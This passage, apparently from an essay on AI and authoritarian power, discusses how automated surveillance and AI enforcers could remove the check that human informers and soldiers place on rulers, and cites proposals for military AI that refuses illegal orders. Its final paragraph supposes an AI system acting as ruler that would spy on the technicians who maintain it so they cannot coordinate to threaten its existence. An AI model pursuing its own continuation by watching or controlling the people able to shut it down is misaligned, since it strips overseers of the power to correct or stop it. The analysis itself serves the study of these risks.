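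Rulers also need people for surveillance, as Pei stresses about China. Automation reduces the number of people who could defect. If a state has a million informers and one in a thousand leaks something each year, there are 1,000 leaks a year. If software and 5,000 engineers replace the informers, the same rate produces five. But an informer usually knows about a few neighbours, while a single engineer, or a contractor like Snowden, may be able to copy a whole database.

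Sania and colleagues found that authoritarian uses of AI resulted from the combined choices of developers, administrators and users. Any of these people could in principle object, but dividing the work among many organisations made it harder to hold anyone responsible, and each person's share may have seemed too small to be worth refusing.

Someone also has to act on what the software finds. The Stasi's informers could not stop about 70,000 people from marching through Leipzig on October 9, 1989, and the security forces waiting nearby held back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human enforcers restrain a government because they can refuse orders and because the government must avoid doing too much harm to the groups they come from.

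Enforcers who want to refuse orders together face the same difficulty as strikers. An officer who will not fire on a crowd takes a much smaller risk if the rest of the unit has privately agreed to do the same. A ruler can monitor officers' messages, as Nagawa describes for civil servants, and can also mislead the officers. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed because they seem certain to, which discourages opposition. A ruler could use the same effect by convincing each officer that the others would obey.

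Many enforcers may not want to refuse. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the technology because their jobs depend on it. This is speculation, but it fits the long history of rulers who pay their guards well.

If machines replaced the enforcers too, this check would disappear unless the machines could also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law, and say that military ones should sometimes reject an order even when a commander insists it is legal. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. These rules might hold in a democracy that adopted them early, but a dictator who wanted obedience would have little reason to keep them and could run a model without such limits.

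A dictator might still have a selfish reason to keep some human enforcers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use humans to control it. A cautious dictator might therefore keep a few people who could switch the AI off, and would probably watch them more closely than anyone else.

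If an AI system were the ruler, it would not need human analysts, because it could read everyone's messages itself. But until robots could do the work, it would need people to repair its power supply and replace its computers. Those technicians could threaten its existence by walking out together, so it would have a strong motive to listen to everything they said to each other.
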